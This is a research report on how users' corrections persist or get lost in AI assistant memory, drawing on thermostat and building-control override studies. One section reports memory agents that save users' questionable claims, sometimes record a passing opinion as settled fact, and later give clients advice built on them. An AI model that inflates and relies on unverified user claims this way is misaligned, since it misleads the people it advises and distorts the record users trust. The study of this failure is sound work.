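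Kwon proposes writing summaries that keep the source and drop the conclusion. A one-prompt version made 49% to 88% of errors correctable when a weak model wrote the notes, and all of them when a frontier model did. The remedy works only if the source is short and easy to identify. If part of a shopping list doesn't fit in the note, the model can add up the rest and give a wrong total without warning. Most experiments used planted errors in puzzles, and Kwon leaves open how much of what real assistants store is of this kind.

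### An old note beside a new one

Whether a saved note is right can depend on when the user makes the correction. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a colleague, Alice, receives administrator rights and loses them the same day. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, recorded this correctly when the same session mentioned both events. Otherwise, they saved a confident statement that Alice was an administrator. A correction in a later session then conflicts with the saved note.

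The competition happens when the software searches the saved notes and passes only the best matches to the model. *STALE* (2026) describes a user who had moved from Seattle to Austin. The assistant answered correctly that the user had moved when asked directly whether they still lived in Seattle. But when the user asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the old note ranked first, the best note about Austin ranked tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle. The user might have had a good reason to ask about their old city, but an assistant that knew of the move could have mentioned it.

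Sometimes the newer note doesn't reach the model. In a case from *SAGE* (2026), the software had stored a note that someone's health had changed from "Excellent" to "Poor". That note ranked outside the top ten, while an older note of a change from "Good" to "Excellent" ranked fourth. The assistant described the person's health as highly positive.

Software that rewrites its notes may also merge the old value with the new one. *StaleBench* (2026) gives the example of a motorcycle racer whose current team became one entry in a list of every team since 2000. An address note rewritten this way might read "Elm Street (2019–2026), Oak Road (2026–)", which would be accurate but would lose the instruction not to use Elm Street.

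Dates can help the model choose between conflicting notes. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) dates every note and, in one version, tells the model to use the most recent value when two conflict. But this works only if the search finds the newer note, which it didn't in the health example.

### Taking back a claim or editing the note

Users also need to correct notes about things they said. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied personal agents that decide what to save. In each of 1,600 tasks, a simulated user made a questionable claim during a five-turn chat. The agent then answered three neutral questions in a fresh session, with access only to its own notes.

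One user said that throwing things away was never right and recommended "Sentimental Archiving", which meant cataloguing and storing everything. The agent saved this as a preference. Later, when asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it told the client to catalogue every item.

Across 16 models and two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases if the agent had saved it and 35.6% if it hadn't. The second figure is well above zero because an agent can take the user's side on such questions without a saved note. Newer models did much better overall, but saving a claim still raised their failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%. In 38.8% of runs, the agents also gave the claim more authority in their notes than the user had, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled fact.

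Mao and colleagues tested several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. Between the two sessions, the simulated user spent two turns either taking the claim back in conversation or asking the agent to correct or delete the note. In another version, the user told the agent to treat all its notes as unverified. The table shows how often the agent still relied on the claim when the later questions were about the same subject:

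| Remedy | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Taking the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Asking the agent to edit the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Treating all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Asking for an edit lowered the failure rate by about six percentage points, roughly twice as much as taking the claim back. The drop was limited because MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, so saved notes could cause only a small part of the failures. Across all subjects, the failure rate was 35.3% for Hermes-Agent and 36.5% for OpenClaw, compared with 30.0% and 32.6% in runs where the agent saved nothing. Editing brought the overall rates down to 29.9% and 30.9%, slightly below the rates in runs with nothing saved.

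Yet after the two turns of editing, about 75% of the saved claims were still in Hermes-Agent's notes and about 77% were still in OpenClaw's. The agents may have softened these claims or added corrections next to them instead of deleting them. That was enough for three questions asked soon afterwards, but the corrections may not last. Hermes-Agent has a background process that rewrites its notes, and a later rewrite could drop a correction and keep the claim.

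Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rates, but it would presumably also weaken correct notes, including "Do not use my old address". A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as editing. As a general policy, however, such an instruction could also lead the agent to save fewer corrections.

How a user phrases a correction may affect whether the agent saves it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that the user presented as a written note, but only 23% of those presented as opinions. An agent might therefore be less likely to save "I've moved, by the way" than "Remember this: from now on, use Oak Road." This is only a reasonable guess, because the benchmark tested questionable claims, not corrections.

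### What the main providers let users change

The providers let users edit saved notes outside a conversation, but the same fact can be stored in several places. In ChatGPT, a user's old address might be in a saved memory, in the chat where the user first mentioned it, and in order confirmations in a connected Gmail account. OpenAI tells users to delete unwanted information everywhere it appears. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat.

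ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the original in place. Users can correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, although the summary may be incomplete and changes can take time to take effect. When an old address reappears, a list of sources below the reply may show where it came from, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that influenced the reply.

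OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends a saved memory for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats. Gemini users can similarly add, edit or delete saved statements such as "Remember that I don't own a car," according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported on August 25 that an update had organised Claude's memory by topic. Users can see, edit and delete everything Claude remembers, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* explains that to edit a topic, the user describes the change and Claude makes it. Claude may not save the user's exact words, so the topic is worth rereading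 afterwards.

Redesigning a memory system can put corrections at risk. When Anthropic moved users to a new version of Claude's memory, it let them export their old memory until September 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* offers this export to people who think Claude forgot something in the move, but anyone who notices a loss after that date can no longer use it.

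### Storing each correction as a record

The academic search tool in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* puts every stored correction into the prompt, so it doesn't rely on a search to find the right one or on a model to summarise it. Each correction contains the user's new wording for a line in an AI-written summary and the source it refers to. The prompt includes an instruction to use that exact wording and leave out the original.

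A chat assistant could store "Replace Elm Street with Oak Road" in the same way. The record would reach the model in every conversation, even if many older notes mentioned Elm Street. But the list would keep growing, and someone would have to remove records that no longer applied. The search tool limits this problem by applying each correction only within the workspace where the user made it.

The evidence that this works is thin. In the study, 18 students used the tool, 18 others wrote their own notes, and both groups returned a week later. The tool's users took an average of 55 seconds to get back into the task, compared with 95 seconds for the others. But the tool also wrote the summaries and checked facts, and the researchers say they can't attribute the difference to any single feature.

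The study also didn't measure how often a regenerated summary kept a user's correction. Participants made an average of 2.9 corrections in the first session and 5.4 in the second, and corrections of factual errors rose from 1.2 to 2.1. These totals don't show whether participants found new errors in newly saved material or some of the old errors came back.

Other studies give indirect evidence. The warning that Lyu and colleagues put before each request worked almost every time, which suggests models follow a single, clearly relevant rule well. But Zhou and colleagues' coding agents often broke the user's rules even when given the full list, so inserting every correction doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

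### Tests that cover months of conversation

A better test would introduce a correction partway through a long history and check what the assistant does in later sessions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) comes close to this design. Its simulated users each have 99 sessions over four months, during which five of their preferences change. Every memory system goes through the same scripted conversation about each change, and the changed preference comes up again in two later sessions. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) penalizes forgetting. Its simulated users make progress on a problem only when the assistant's help suits their preferences, and otherwise they have to explain those preferences.

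One change in a user's life often leads to others. Someone who moves house may also have a new commute and a tighter budget. An assistant that updated only the address would pass a simple memory test but still give outdated advice. In *HorizonBench* (2026), each life event changes two to five connected preferences. *HorizonBench* surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to make these changes realistic.

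*PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that conflict with what the user said earlier. The researchers created 100 simulated users, each with a conversation history of about 160,000 tokens, or word fragments. Some requests for advice fitted the history, while others rested on a mistaken recollection of past events. When GPT-5-mini received a summary of the relevant events, its advice was consistent with the user's history for 99% of the requests that fitted it, but only 12% of those based on a mistaken recollection. The open model Qwen3-30B scored 84% and 17%.

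Both models are small, and they scored higher, at 67% and 71%, when the request conflicted with a longer-term pattern in the user's life. Still, a failed search doesn't explain the low scores, because the models were given the relevant facts. If the user who moved asks for a letter and gives the old address out of habit, an assistant might well use it, even with the correction in its prompt.

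## How long an override should last and who may end it

A user corrects an address, then a month later absent-mindedly gives the assistant the old one. Whether the correction still applies depends on its *duration* (how long it stays in force), its *scope* (which letters it covers) and *authority* (the right to make, replace or end an override). Authority determines whether the user's careless remark can cancel the deliberate correction.

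Many systems use one rule to determine both how long an override lasts and who may end it. For example, a thermostat that drops every override at the next scheduled change limits how long the override lasts, but it also gives the schedule priority over the user's setting.

### One evening under five rules

The Nest patent by Matsuoka and colleagues describes four ways to end a temporary change, and an indefinite hold is a fifth option. Suppose a winter schedule sets 66°F from 4 p.m., 70°F from 7 p.m. and 62°F from 10 p.m., and a resident turns the dial to 72°F at 6 p.m. If a rule uses a timer, it runs for two hours.

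| Rule for ending the override | 7:30 p.m. | 8:30 p.m. | 10:30 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time, return to the value in force before the change | 72°F | 66°F | 62°F |
| End at the next scheduled setpoint | 70°F | 70°F | 62°F |
| After a fixed time, resume whatever the schedule then sets | 72°F | 70°F | 62°F |
| End at the next setpoint in the opposite direction | 72°F | 72°F | 62°F |
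| Hold indefinitely | 72°F | 72°F | 72°F |

Returning to the earlier value gives the oddest result. The thermostat skips the 7 p.m. increase and goes back to 66°F from 8 until 10, so a resident who wanted more heat gets a setting 4°F lower than if they had never touched the dial.

Matsuoka and colleagues say that ending an override at the next scheduled setpoint is "often desirable" because people often expect a manual setting to last until then. The rule is easy to explain, but the duration depends on when someone turns the dial. An override at 6:55 p.m. would last five minutes if the next scheduled change came at 7 p.m., while one at 10:05 p.m. would last nearly eight hours if the next change came at 6 a.m.

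The opposite-direction rule suits this resident best, since a scheduled increase is no reason to cancel a request for more warmth. It would work much worse for someone who turned the heating down to 64°F at 6 p.m., because the 7 p.m. increase would end that override after one hour, compared with four hours for the resident who chose 72°F.

No single timer suits everyone either. In the logs that Kane and Sharma studied, many early-evening changes lasted 1.5 to 3 hours, but the longest ones lasted 6 to 12 hours overnight. A two-hour timer would end those overnight changes hours early, while the person was asleep. But the logs can't show how long people wanted their settings to last, because they record only how long each one did last, and the schedule cut some short.

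Some designs deliberately make overrides in one direction easier to keep than overrides in the other. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) tested a Honeywell thermostat that offered to make a temporary change permanent only if the change saved energy. Users who wanted a permanently warmer room had to edit the schedule or keep turning up the heat.

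### How buildings rank competing commands

In a large building, a schedule, an energy-saving program and a member of staff may send conflicting commands to the same equipment. BACnet, a communication standard for building systems, resolves these conflicts with a *priority array*, a set of 16 slots for a single value such as a room's setpoint. According to Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*, level 1 is for manual life-safety commands, level 2 for automatic life-safety commands and level 8 for a manual operator. Most other levels have no fixed use, and according to Chipkin's *BACnet*, the developer usually decides how to assign them.

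The filled slot with the lowest number controls the equipment. If every slot is empty, a default value applies, as the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* adds that a program withdraws a command by writing an empty value, NULL, to the same slot.

Suppose an office runs its air conditioning in summer. The schedule writes at level 16, an energy-saving optimiser at level 12, and the building operator at level 8.

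| Time | Event | Level 8 | Level 12 | Level 16 | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m. | The schedule starts the working day | empty | empty | 72°F | 72°F |
| 2 p.m. | The optimiser reduces cooling | empty | 76°F | 72°F | 76°F |
| 2:30 p.m. | The operator responds to a complaint | 73°F | 76°F | 72°F | 73°F |
| 6 p.m. | The schedule switches to its night setting | 73°F | 76°F | 82°F | 73°F |
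| 7 p.m. | The optimiser withdraws its command | 73°F | empty | 82°F | 73°F |
| 9 a.m. next day | The operator releases the override, after the schedule has returned to 72°F | empty | empty | 72°F | 72°F |

The operator's command stops the optimiser from changing the office temperature all afternoon. But it also keeps the air conditioning at 73°F through the night, when the schedule would have let the empty office warm up to 82°F. The priority rule has no time limit, so the override stays in effect if the operator forgets it.

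Releasing an override does not necessarily restore the previous value. If the operator had released this one at 7:30 p.m., the setpoint would have gone to 82°F, a value that had not been in effect at any point that day. Releasing it at 5 p.m. would have brought back the optimiser's 76°F, and the person who complained might well have thought the system had ignored the correction.

The array's main advantage is that a temporary command doesn't erase the commands below it. BACnet also has ordinary values without an array, where the last write overwrites all earlier ones, according to Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*. A write can also overwrite an earlier one at the same level of the array. If a second operator writes 70°F at level 8, the first operator's 73°F is gone, and releasing the 70°F won't bring it back. The array also ranks commands by their source, not by how good the reasons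 for them are, so an operator's hasty guess outranks a well-tested optimiser.

### Overrides that nobody ends

Residents complain about overrides that end too soon, but building managers often find that overrides last too long. Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal (2016), in *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems*, interviewed ten people who ran or advised on building systems in the United States. Operators commonly overrode a setting to carry out a repair and then forgot to release the override. One consultant described leaving equipment running "flat out" as a temporary measure when too busy to fix the underlying problem, and said the override then "just stays for weeks or years".

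The software made this worse because it kept only a limited number of past actions and didn't let operators attach a note to an override. A colleague who found the setting a year later had no easy way to tell whether it was a mistake or was still protecting a damaged machine. More alarms would not necessarily have helped, because one operator already had over 100,000 unresolved alerts.

Occupants can cause similar waste. *The After-Hours HVAC Blind Spot*, a trade article from Buildings, describes push buttons that turn on heating or cooling outside working hours and often run the equipment far longer than necessary. The occupant who presses the button doesn't see the bill, and because the buttons rarely identify who pressed them, whoever pays it doesn't know whom to ask.

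The size of the problem is hard to establish. utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* describes a power outage that reset a set of buildings and cleared their forgotten overrides. Weather-adjusted energy consumption was 8% to 25% lower afterwards, depending on the building. But utiliVisor sells energy services and had earlier helped to optimise the system. There was also no comparison group, and the outage reset everything else too, so the overrides may not account for the whole drop.

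Broader surveys confirm that the problem is familiar. *Improving Commercial Building Operations through Building Re-tuning* (Katipamula and Fernandez, 2020) reviewed 151 buildings and included removing manual overrides in a list of 147 possible improvements. The median saving was 12% in the 69 buildings with savings data, but that figure combines all the improvements each building made, so it doesn't show how much removing overrides saved. The review also found that staff needed to know they could make minor changes without risk of reprisal. Someone who finds an old override may leave it alone because nobody has said who is allowed to remove it.

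Fowler (2014), writing for an engineering firm, proposed a physical button for overrides that expire after a set period, such as 24 hours, which staff could adjust within limits. Fowler stressed that operators must still be able to override the system. Making overrides difficult would mean fewer are forgotten, but it would also prevent necessary ones.

In a newer approach, software finds old overrides and prompts a person to review them. *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, by Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues, describes software that monitors the BACnet priority array and flags any manual override older than a chosen limit. In one field test, a chilled-water valve was fully open and the air was still too warm. Shortly after 2 p.m., an override partly closed the valve, which made the problem worse. By about 9 the next morning, the software had diagnosed the fault,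 and it released the override once an operator authorised it.

Granderson and colleagues recommend that staff make the final decision to release an override. This takes more of their time than automatic expiry, but an override's age doesn't show whether someone still needs it.

### Do lasting overrides waste energy?

A thermostat override can waste or save energy, depending on whether it keeps the house warmer or cooler than the schedule would. Holding a house at 72°F through winter nights uses more energy than a schedule that drops to 62°F, while holding it at 60°F during a week away uses less than a schedule that keeps warming the empty house.

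Brandon and colleagues provide the best evidence on how people's choices affect savings. They recruited 1,385 households in California and randomly offered about half of them free installation of the Honeywell thermostat. About 73% of the households offered the thermostat got one. They then compared energy use over 18 months, adjusting for the homes that declined the thermostat or couldn't have it.

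Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for natural gas. In the trial, the thermostats lowered electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, and neither effect was statistically significant. The margin of error for gas runs from a saving of about 2% to an increase of about 6%, which excludes the predicted saving. For electricity, the margin is about 4% in either direction, so a saving of 1.3% remains possible.

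Overrides may explain the disappointing result. According to the thermostats' logs, people scheduled sensible temperatures, with a median close to the government's recommendations, but overrode them an average of 1.7 times a day. Most of these overrides used more energy than the schedule would have. In Kane and Sharma's logs, changes that saved energy and changes that used more were more evenly split, possibly because the logs included people undoing their own earlier increases.

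However, Brandon and colleagues randomly assigned thermostats, not overrides, so the trial can't show that overrides cancelled the savings. When they grouped the thermostat owners by how often they overrode the schedule, most groups used about as much gas as the homes without the new thermostat. Only the tenth who overrode it most often used significantly more, by 0.449 therms a day, or about 32% of the comparison group's average use.

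That top tenth contained a few dozen homes at most, and the overrides may not have caused the increase. The calculation compared each home's gas use with its own earlier use, so a large or draughty house can't explain the difference by itself. But a new baby or an illness could make a family both use more gas and override the schedule more often. Similarly, in an observational study by Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner, only a small group of often-overridden thermostats performed worse.

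Both results concern how often people override a thermostat, not how long each override lasts. A permanent hold counts as a single override, while someone who overrides five times a day may be making short changes. The logs also covered only July 2012 to January 2013, soon after installation, when people were still getting used to the device.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a short time limit on every household override. The case for one is stronger in commercial buildings, where a forgotten override can keep large equipment running in empty rooms.

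### When the electricity company changes the setpoint

Earlier research that Méndez and colleagues cite found that overrides eliminated nearly half of the potential reduction in demand in utility programs that change setpoints at peak times. The size of the imposed change was a key predictor of how soon people overrode it. This fits the much lower override rates in the two British heat-pump trials, where most people hardly noticed the changes.

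The potential reduction assumes that nobody refuses, so losing half of it is not necessarily a failure. A company that needs to cut demand by 50 megawatts and expects to lose half can enrol homes with a potential of 100 megawatts. It can also make smaller changes in more homes.

The company that ran the Texas program said participants had agreed to its terms, but the person who enrolled may be at work while an elderly parent is at home in the heat. The account holder can reasonably decide whether to join the program and accept the lower bill. Whoever is in the house should be able to end a particular event at the thermostat, because they bear the discomfort and may be the only one who knows that somebody is ill. The company can then withhold its payment for that event.

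One objection is that too many refusals could leave the grid short of power. Requests that leave people in control can still reduce electricity use somewhat. In Brandon and colleagues' trial, homes with the new thermostat used 4.0% less electricity than those without it on 18 days when the utility PG&E asked customers to save. The hourly figures suggest that these homes began saving before the peak period and lost some of the benefit before it ended. Separate alerts from the state's grid operator had no significant effect, so appeals are not a dependable substitute for direct control.

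In a real shortage, exempting one household increases the burden on others. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, simulated a day when a power company had to withhold 76.51 megawatt-hours from its customers. Under an ordinary cost-minimising program, customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 49.72 megawatt-hours. A rule that protected them reduced their loss to 14.22, but the total stayed the same, so everyone else's loss rose from 26.78 to 62.29. The data were synthetic, but any fixed shortage involves the same trade-off. Not everyone can have a right to refuse in that situation, so someone has to decide whose needs come first.

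### Which overrides should expire

An expiry rule can end an override too early or too late, and the better rule depends on who would notice each mistake and how much harm it would do. A resident who loses an evening setting will often feel the change eventually and can turn the dial again, but a fan can run all night in an empty office without anyone noticing. Overrides from after-hours buttons and temporary settings for routine repairs should therefore expire unless someone renews them.

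It is often better to end an override at an event than after a set number of hours. In another of Mushkani's simulations, older people stay at a community centre until 10 p.m., but the heating drops to its night setting at 8. A staff override removed two hours of discomfort and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours. A one-hour timer would have left people cold for the second hour, while an override with no end would have heated an empty building until morning. The best time to end the override is when the last person leaves, provided the building can detect that reliably.

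Lasting preferences shouldn't expire just because time has passed. Someone whose medical condition requires a warm bedroom shouldn't have to renew the setting every two hours or every month. Nest applies this principle through anchor setpoints, which protect manual schedule entries from later learning.

Overrides that protect someone should not expire on a timer either, and should generally last until someone deliberately lifts them. If a technician stops a fan to work on it, a timer must not restart it. Permission to bypass a protection should generally end with the task that required it, because forgetting to withdraw it leaves people exposed. If the technician switches off an alarm for a test, the alarm should come back on by itself when the test ends.

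Mushkani's proposal for city systems lets people with more authority override an algorithm for longer. An engineer on duty could stop it for up to four hours if there was an immediate danger. A city official could pause it for up to 72 hours when measures of fairness, accessibility or service passed agreed limits, and a civic board could suspend it for up to 30 days. This lets one person act quickly without gaining indefinite control. But if the danger remains after four hours, the algorithm shouldn't restart automatically, and someone with more authority should have to decide what happens next.

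Control by software can also expire. In the systems that Granderson and colleagues describe, the outside program regularly sends the building a "heartbeat" signal, most commonly every five minutes. If the signal stops, the building returns to its own control program, so a lost connection can't leave the outside program's last command in force for months.

People also forget restrictions that have no end date. A valve that an operator partly closed for a good reason in March may be causing trouble in August. The remedy is to ask a responsible person periodically whether the restriction is still necessary, and to leave it in place until they answer.

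### Applying the rules to an AI assistant

None of these building studies tested AI assistants, but their reasoning carries over to many ordinary instructions.

| Instruction | When it should end | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|
| "Use American spelling in this letter" | When the letter is finished | The user |
| "You may delete files in this folder" | When the task is finished, or sooner if the user withdraws it | The user, or anyone entitled to stop the agent |
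| "Do not use my old address" | When the user changes it | The user |
| "Never send customer data outside the company" | When the company changes it | The company |

An assistant should store temporary and lasting instructions separately. Suppose a user who normally wants British spelling asks for American spelling in one letter. If the assistant replaces its only note with "American spelling", it will use the wrong spelling in the next letter. Keeping both instructions, as a BACnet priority array would, lets the British preference apply again when the letter is finished.

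The old address is a harder case. Normally, a user's latest request should outrank a stored correction, since people need to be able to make exceptions and change their minds. Under that rule, the assistant would use the old address. But the user made the correction deliberately and may have requested the old address by mistake, and a letter with the wrong return address is hard to get back once it is sent. The assistant could settle this by asking, "You asked me not to use Elm Street. Do you want it for this letter?" If the user says yes, the assistant should treat the letter as an exception and keep the correction for later ones.

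The assistant should ask like this only when a request contradicts an explicit correction and a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. If someone who prefers short answers asks for a detailed report, the assistant can just write the report.

BACnet is less helpful when two users disagree, because two commands at the same level overwrite each other. If two colleagues share an assistant and one wants one-page reports while the other wants full detail, each instruction should apply only to the reports of the person who gave it. A joint report needs someone with authority over it. If the colleagues haven't agreed who that is, the assistant should tell them about the conflict rather than follow whoever wrote last and delete the other person's instruction.

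Safety limits need more authority than a user's correction, just as life-safety commands outrank a building operator's, but they should restrict no more than necessary. Suppose a user tells an agent to send files without asking for confirmation, but the company requires confirmation for recipients outside the organisation. The agent should ask before sending files outside and keep sending internal files without asking. If the company later drops its rule, the user's original instruction should apply in full without the user repeating it. In a building, an operator's setting likewise returns when the fire system releases its command, if the setting is still in its slot.

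This ranking works only if the assistant recognises that two instructions conflict. All the commands in a BACnet array concern the same value, so any difference between them is obvious. "Keep the client informed" and "don't email anyone without my approval" conflict only in some situations, and the assistant has to notice when it is in one of them.

A user with authority over an instruction can also be wrong about the facts. The user can decide which address the assistant should use, but saving a mistaken claim doesn't make it true. The SWE-Touch tests showed that keeping a user's code edit doesn't remove a bug the edit causes.

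## How to show users the state of their overrides

Rules about how long an override lasts and who may end it help only if people can see how those rules apply to the setting in front of them. A user needs to know five things:

| What the user needs to know | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What is in force | 72°F | A timeout of 60 seconds |
| Who or what set it | Someone at the dial, at 6 p.m. | The user's edit, at 10:01 |
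| Its scope | Living room, this evening | This line of this file |
| When it ends | 10 p.m. | When the user changes it |
| What the system learned | Nothing, schedule unchanged | No rule for other projects |

An assistant with memory has more to show, and users can't easily tell whether its account is complete. In *HEAMS* (2026), a test of six memory systems, a user asks an agent what its memory holds on a topic. A judge then checks whether the answer omits or invents anything, gives each memory's source, and notes which memories are out of date. A model's description can fail any of these checks, so showing users the stored records is safer. *HEAMS* also calls for interfaces where people can correct or delete individual memories themselves.

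Users given a list of records still have to read it. *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that people have to notice what the system should not have kept, then repair it one memory at a time. Yang and Newman found that most Nest owners paid less attention to their schedules once they had settled in. The five items should therefore appear where people already look, especially when an override begins and when it is about to end.

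### What Yang and Newman proposed

Yang and Newman drew three proposals from their interviews. *Exception flagging* would let the thermostat learn from ordinary adjustments but ignore any that residents marked as unusual. The Californian family could have marked the lower temperature as being for their daughter's visit.

Yang and Newman thought this would be simple to program but hard to design, because people may not know when they change a setting that the change is an exception. Someone who turns up the heating on the first cold evening of October can't be sure what they will want next week. Labelling exceptions afterwards might be easier, but Yang and Newman did not know how or when to ask users to do it.

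The system could prompt the user only when it is about to change the schedule. After two similar overrides, a thermostat could display "You chose 72°F on Monday and Tuesday. Use it every weekday?" By then the resident has had two evenings to form a view, and most one-off changes never lead to a prompt. If nobody answers, the thermostat doesn't learn a lasting preference, as with the Suggestions setting on the newest Nest.

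*Incidental intelligibility* means explaining a system in small pieces during tasks people are already doing, since few of them will study it otherwise. In 2016, *Reef* (Huang, Liang and colleagues) tested the idea with 11 people, who acted out scenes in a house using mock-ups of a thermostat app. In one scene, participants imagined that they were ill and cold, but the thermostat wrongly classified them as comfortable and suggested a lower temperature. If they refused, it gave a possible reason for the mistake.

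Almost none of the participants who saw this explanation wanted to read it. They just wanted to turn up the heating, and one said, "I don't want to debug it." Some found the explanation honest, and one said that discovering the limitation on their own would have destroyed their faith in the device. In a calmer scene about planning the week ahead, most participants accepted a schedule that the thermostat had changed without asking. These were reactions to imagined situations, but they suggest putting the button that fixes the problem first and the explanation behind it.

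*Constrained engagement* means asking people for occasional, considered input without overwhelming them. People have information that sensors miss, such as that five guests are coming to dinner in an hour. Yang and Newman thought the Nest mostly achieved constrained engagement because it was pleasant to use. One participant noticed that his air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day, so he raised the setting by one degree, which cut the running time to six or seven hours, and he accepted the discomfort because the decision was his own.

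The main drawback of all three proposals is that they take up the user's attention. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, found that users distinguish between a system using a memory and announcing that it remembers. An assistant that began every letter with "As you asked, I have not used your old address" would soon become tiresome. The assistant can instead apply the correction without comment and notify the user only when it is about to depart from that correction.

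### Announcing a movement before it happens

Meerbeek and colleagues tested an interface that showed the status of automated blinds and what they were about to do. They ran two experiments with 72 people in total, using blinds on a virtual window. With the interface, people were more satisfied, made fewer corrections after automatic movements and followed the system's suggestions more often than with the original system.

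Fewer corrections could mean that people understood the movements better, or that the signals discouraged them from objecting. The higher satisfaction makes discouragement less likely. But experiments with a virtual window can't show whether office workers would start to ignore the signals after a few months. An advance signal also doesn't help someone who is asleep or out of the room.

### Asking before changing the schedule

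ThermoCoach, a research system tested in the summer of 2014, asked residents to approve a new schedule before it took effect. For six weeks, sensors recorded when each home was occupied. The system then emailed the residents their current schedule beside three alternatives, with predicted savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and the expected effect on comfort. They could activate a schedule with one click or edit it first.

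Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues report in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* that ThermoCoach saved 4.7% more energy than programming a Nest by hand and 12.4% more than the Nest's automatic features. The trial was small, with 39 homes over three months, according to Pisharoty (2014) in *ThermoCoach*. The later interviews covered 36 homes, 13 of which had received suggestions. With about a dozen homes in each group, a few unusual households could account for much of the 4.7% difference.

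The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of asking residents for approval, because ThermoCoach proposed schedules designed to save energy, while the Nest learned from adjustments that people often made for comfort. A version of ThermoCoach that imposed its schedules might have saved more energy, at least until residents overrode them.

The suggestions changed what people did. Fifteen of the 36 homes had kept the same temperature all day. All six of those that received suggestions adopted a schedule with energy-saving periods, and none of the other nine did. Of the 13 homes that received suggestions, eight accepted one and five declined. A woman with pet rabbits thought the proposed 87°F was far too hot, but the system didn't take pets into account, so it could not have detected the problem.

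But people didn't always know what they had approved. A participant called Liz accepted a schedule that included a setting of 83°F. She later saw 83°F on the thermostat several times and kept turning it down, without realising it came from the schedule. She found out in the final interview, about two months after the suggestions went out. The residents of another home chose a schedule that failed to activate, and didn't discover until their final interview that they were still using their old one.

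A display reading "83°F, from the schedule you accepted in August" would have shown Liz where to look. She also proposed an email telling users that they keep overriding a recommendation and suggesting a better one. The system would then respond to repeated overrides by checking with users instead of assuming what they want.

### Keeping a correction from fading

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, go further and let users correct the system's reasoning. Their rules require explanations that are accurate and complete without overwhelming people. Users should be able to make corrections directly in the explanation and easily reverse them. The system should always honour this feedback, and they cite Yang and Newman's finding that people stop correcting a system that seems to ignore them. It should also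 show even the small changes that the feedback causes.

Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages about hockey and baseball by the words they contain. Users can drag a bar to make a word count more towards one topic, which the program treats as extra, imaginary occurrences of that word. It estimates the probability of a word w in a topic c as

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

Here F is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages for that topic, p is the number of imaginary occurrences, and the sums cover all words. Suppose "ice" occurs 10 times in the hockey messages and the user's adjustment raises p to 20, so that the adjustment supplies two-thirds of p + F. If further training messages raise F to 100, the adjustment's share falls to one-sixth. The correction is still there, but it has much less influence. EluciDebug prevents this by raising p in proportion to F, in this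 case to 200.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program with 77 people, who had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version, and 37 could only label whole messages. People with the full version scored 52% higher on a test of how the system worked. Each of their actions improved accuracy up to twice as much as the other group's, and their final systems scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77.

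Simple labelling did better in one analysis, in which the program could use every word in the labelled messages. The labelling group's systems scored 0.94 and the other group's 0.87. The labelling group had labelled an average of 182 messages, compared with the other group's 47, so the explanation tools may have distracted people from labelling, an easier and effective kind of feedback. But a thermostat would take more than six months to collect 182 examples at the average of 0.9 manual changes a day in Kane and Sharma's homes.

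Kulesza and colleagues acknowledge that always honouring feedback also leaves open what a system should do when new feedback contradicts old feedback. Their experiment shows that people can correct a system faster when they understand it, but it was too short to show that corrections last for months.

### What Microsoft's guidelines cover

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, condenses more than 150 recommendations into 18 guidelines. Several apply to overrides. A system should be easy to correct, explain why it acted, adapt cautiously, offer global controls and show how a user's action will affect its future behaviour.

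Forty-nine design practitioners looked for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products. They found the guidelines on explanations and global controls relevant, but reported more violations than applications of them. The exercise tested the guidelines' relevance and clarity but did not test whether following them prevents reversions.

Microsoft's *Guideline 18*, "Notify users about changes", covers new or updated capabilities, such as a fitness tracker that has become better at counting steps on hills. A thermostat could follow this guideline and still undo a setting without notice. The guideline about future behaviour is more useful because it supports telling someone adjusting the dial how long the new temperature will last and whether the thermostat will learn it.

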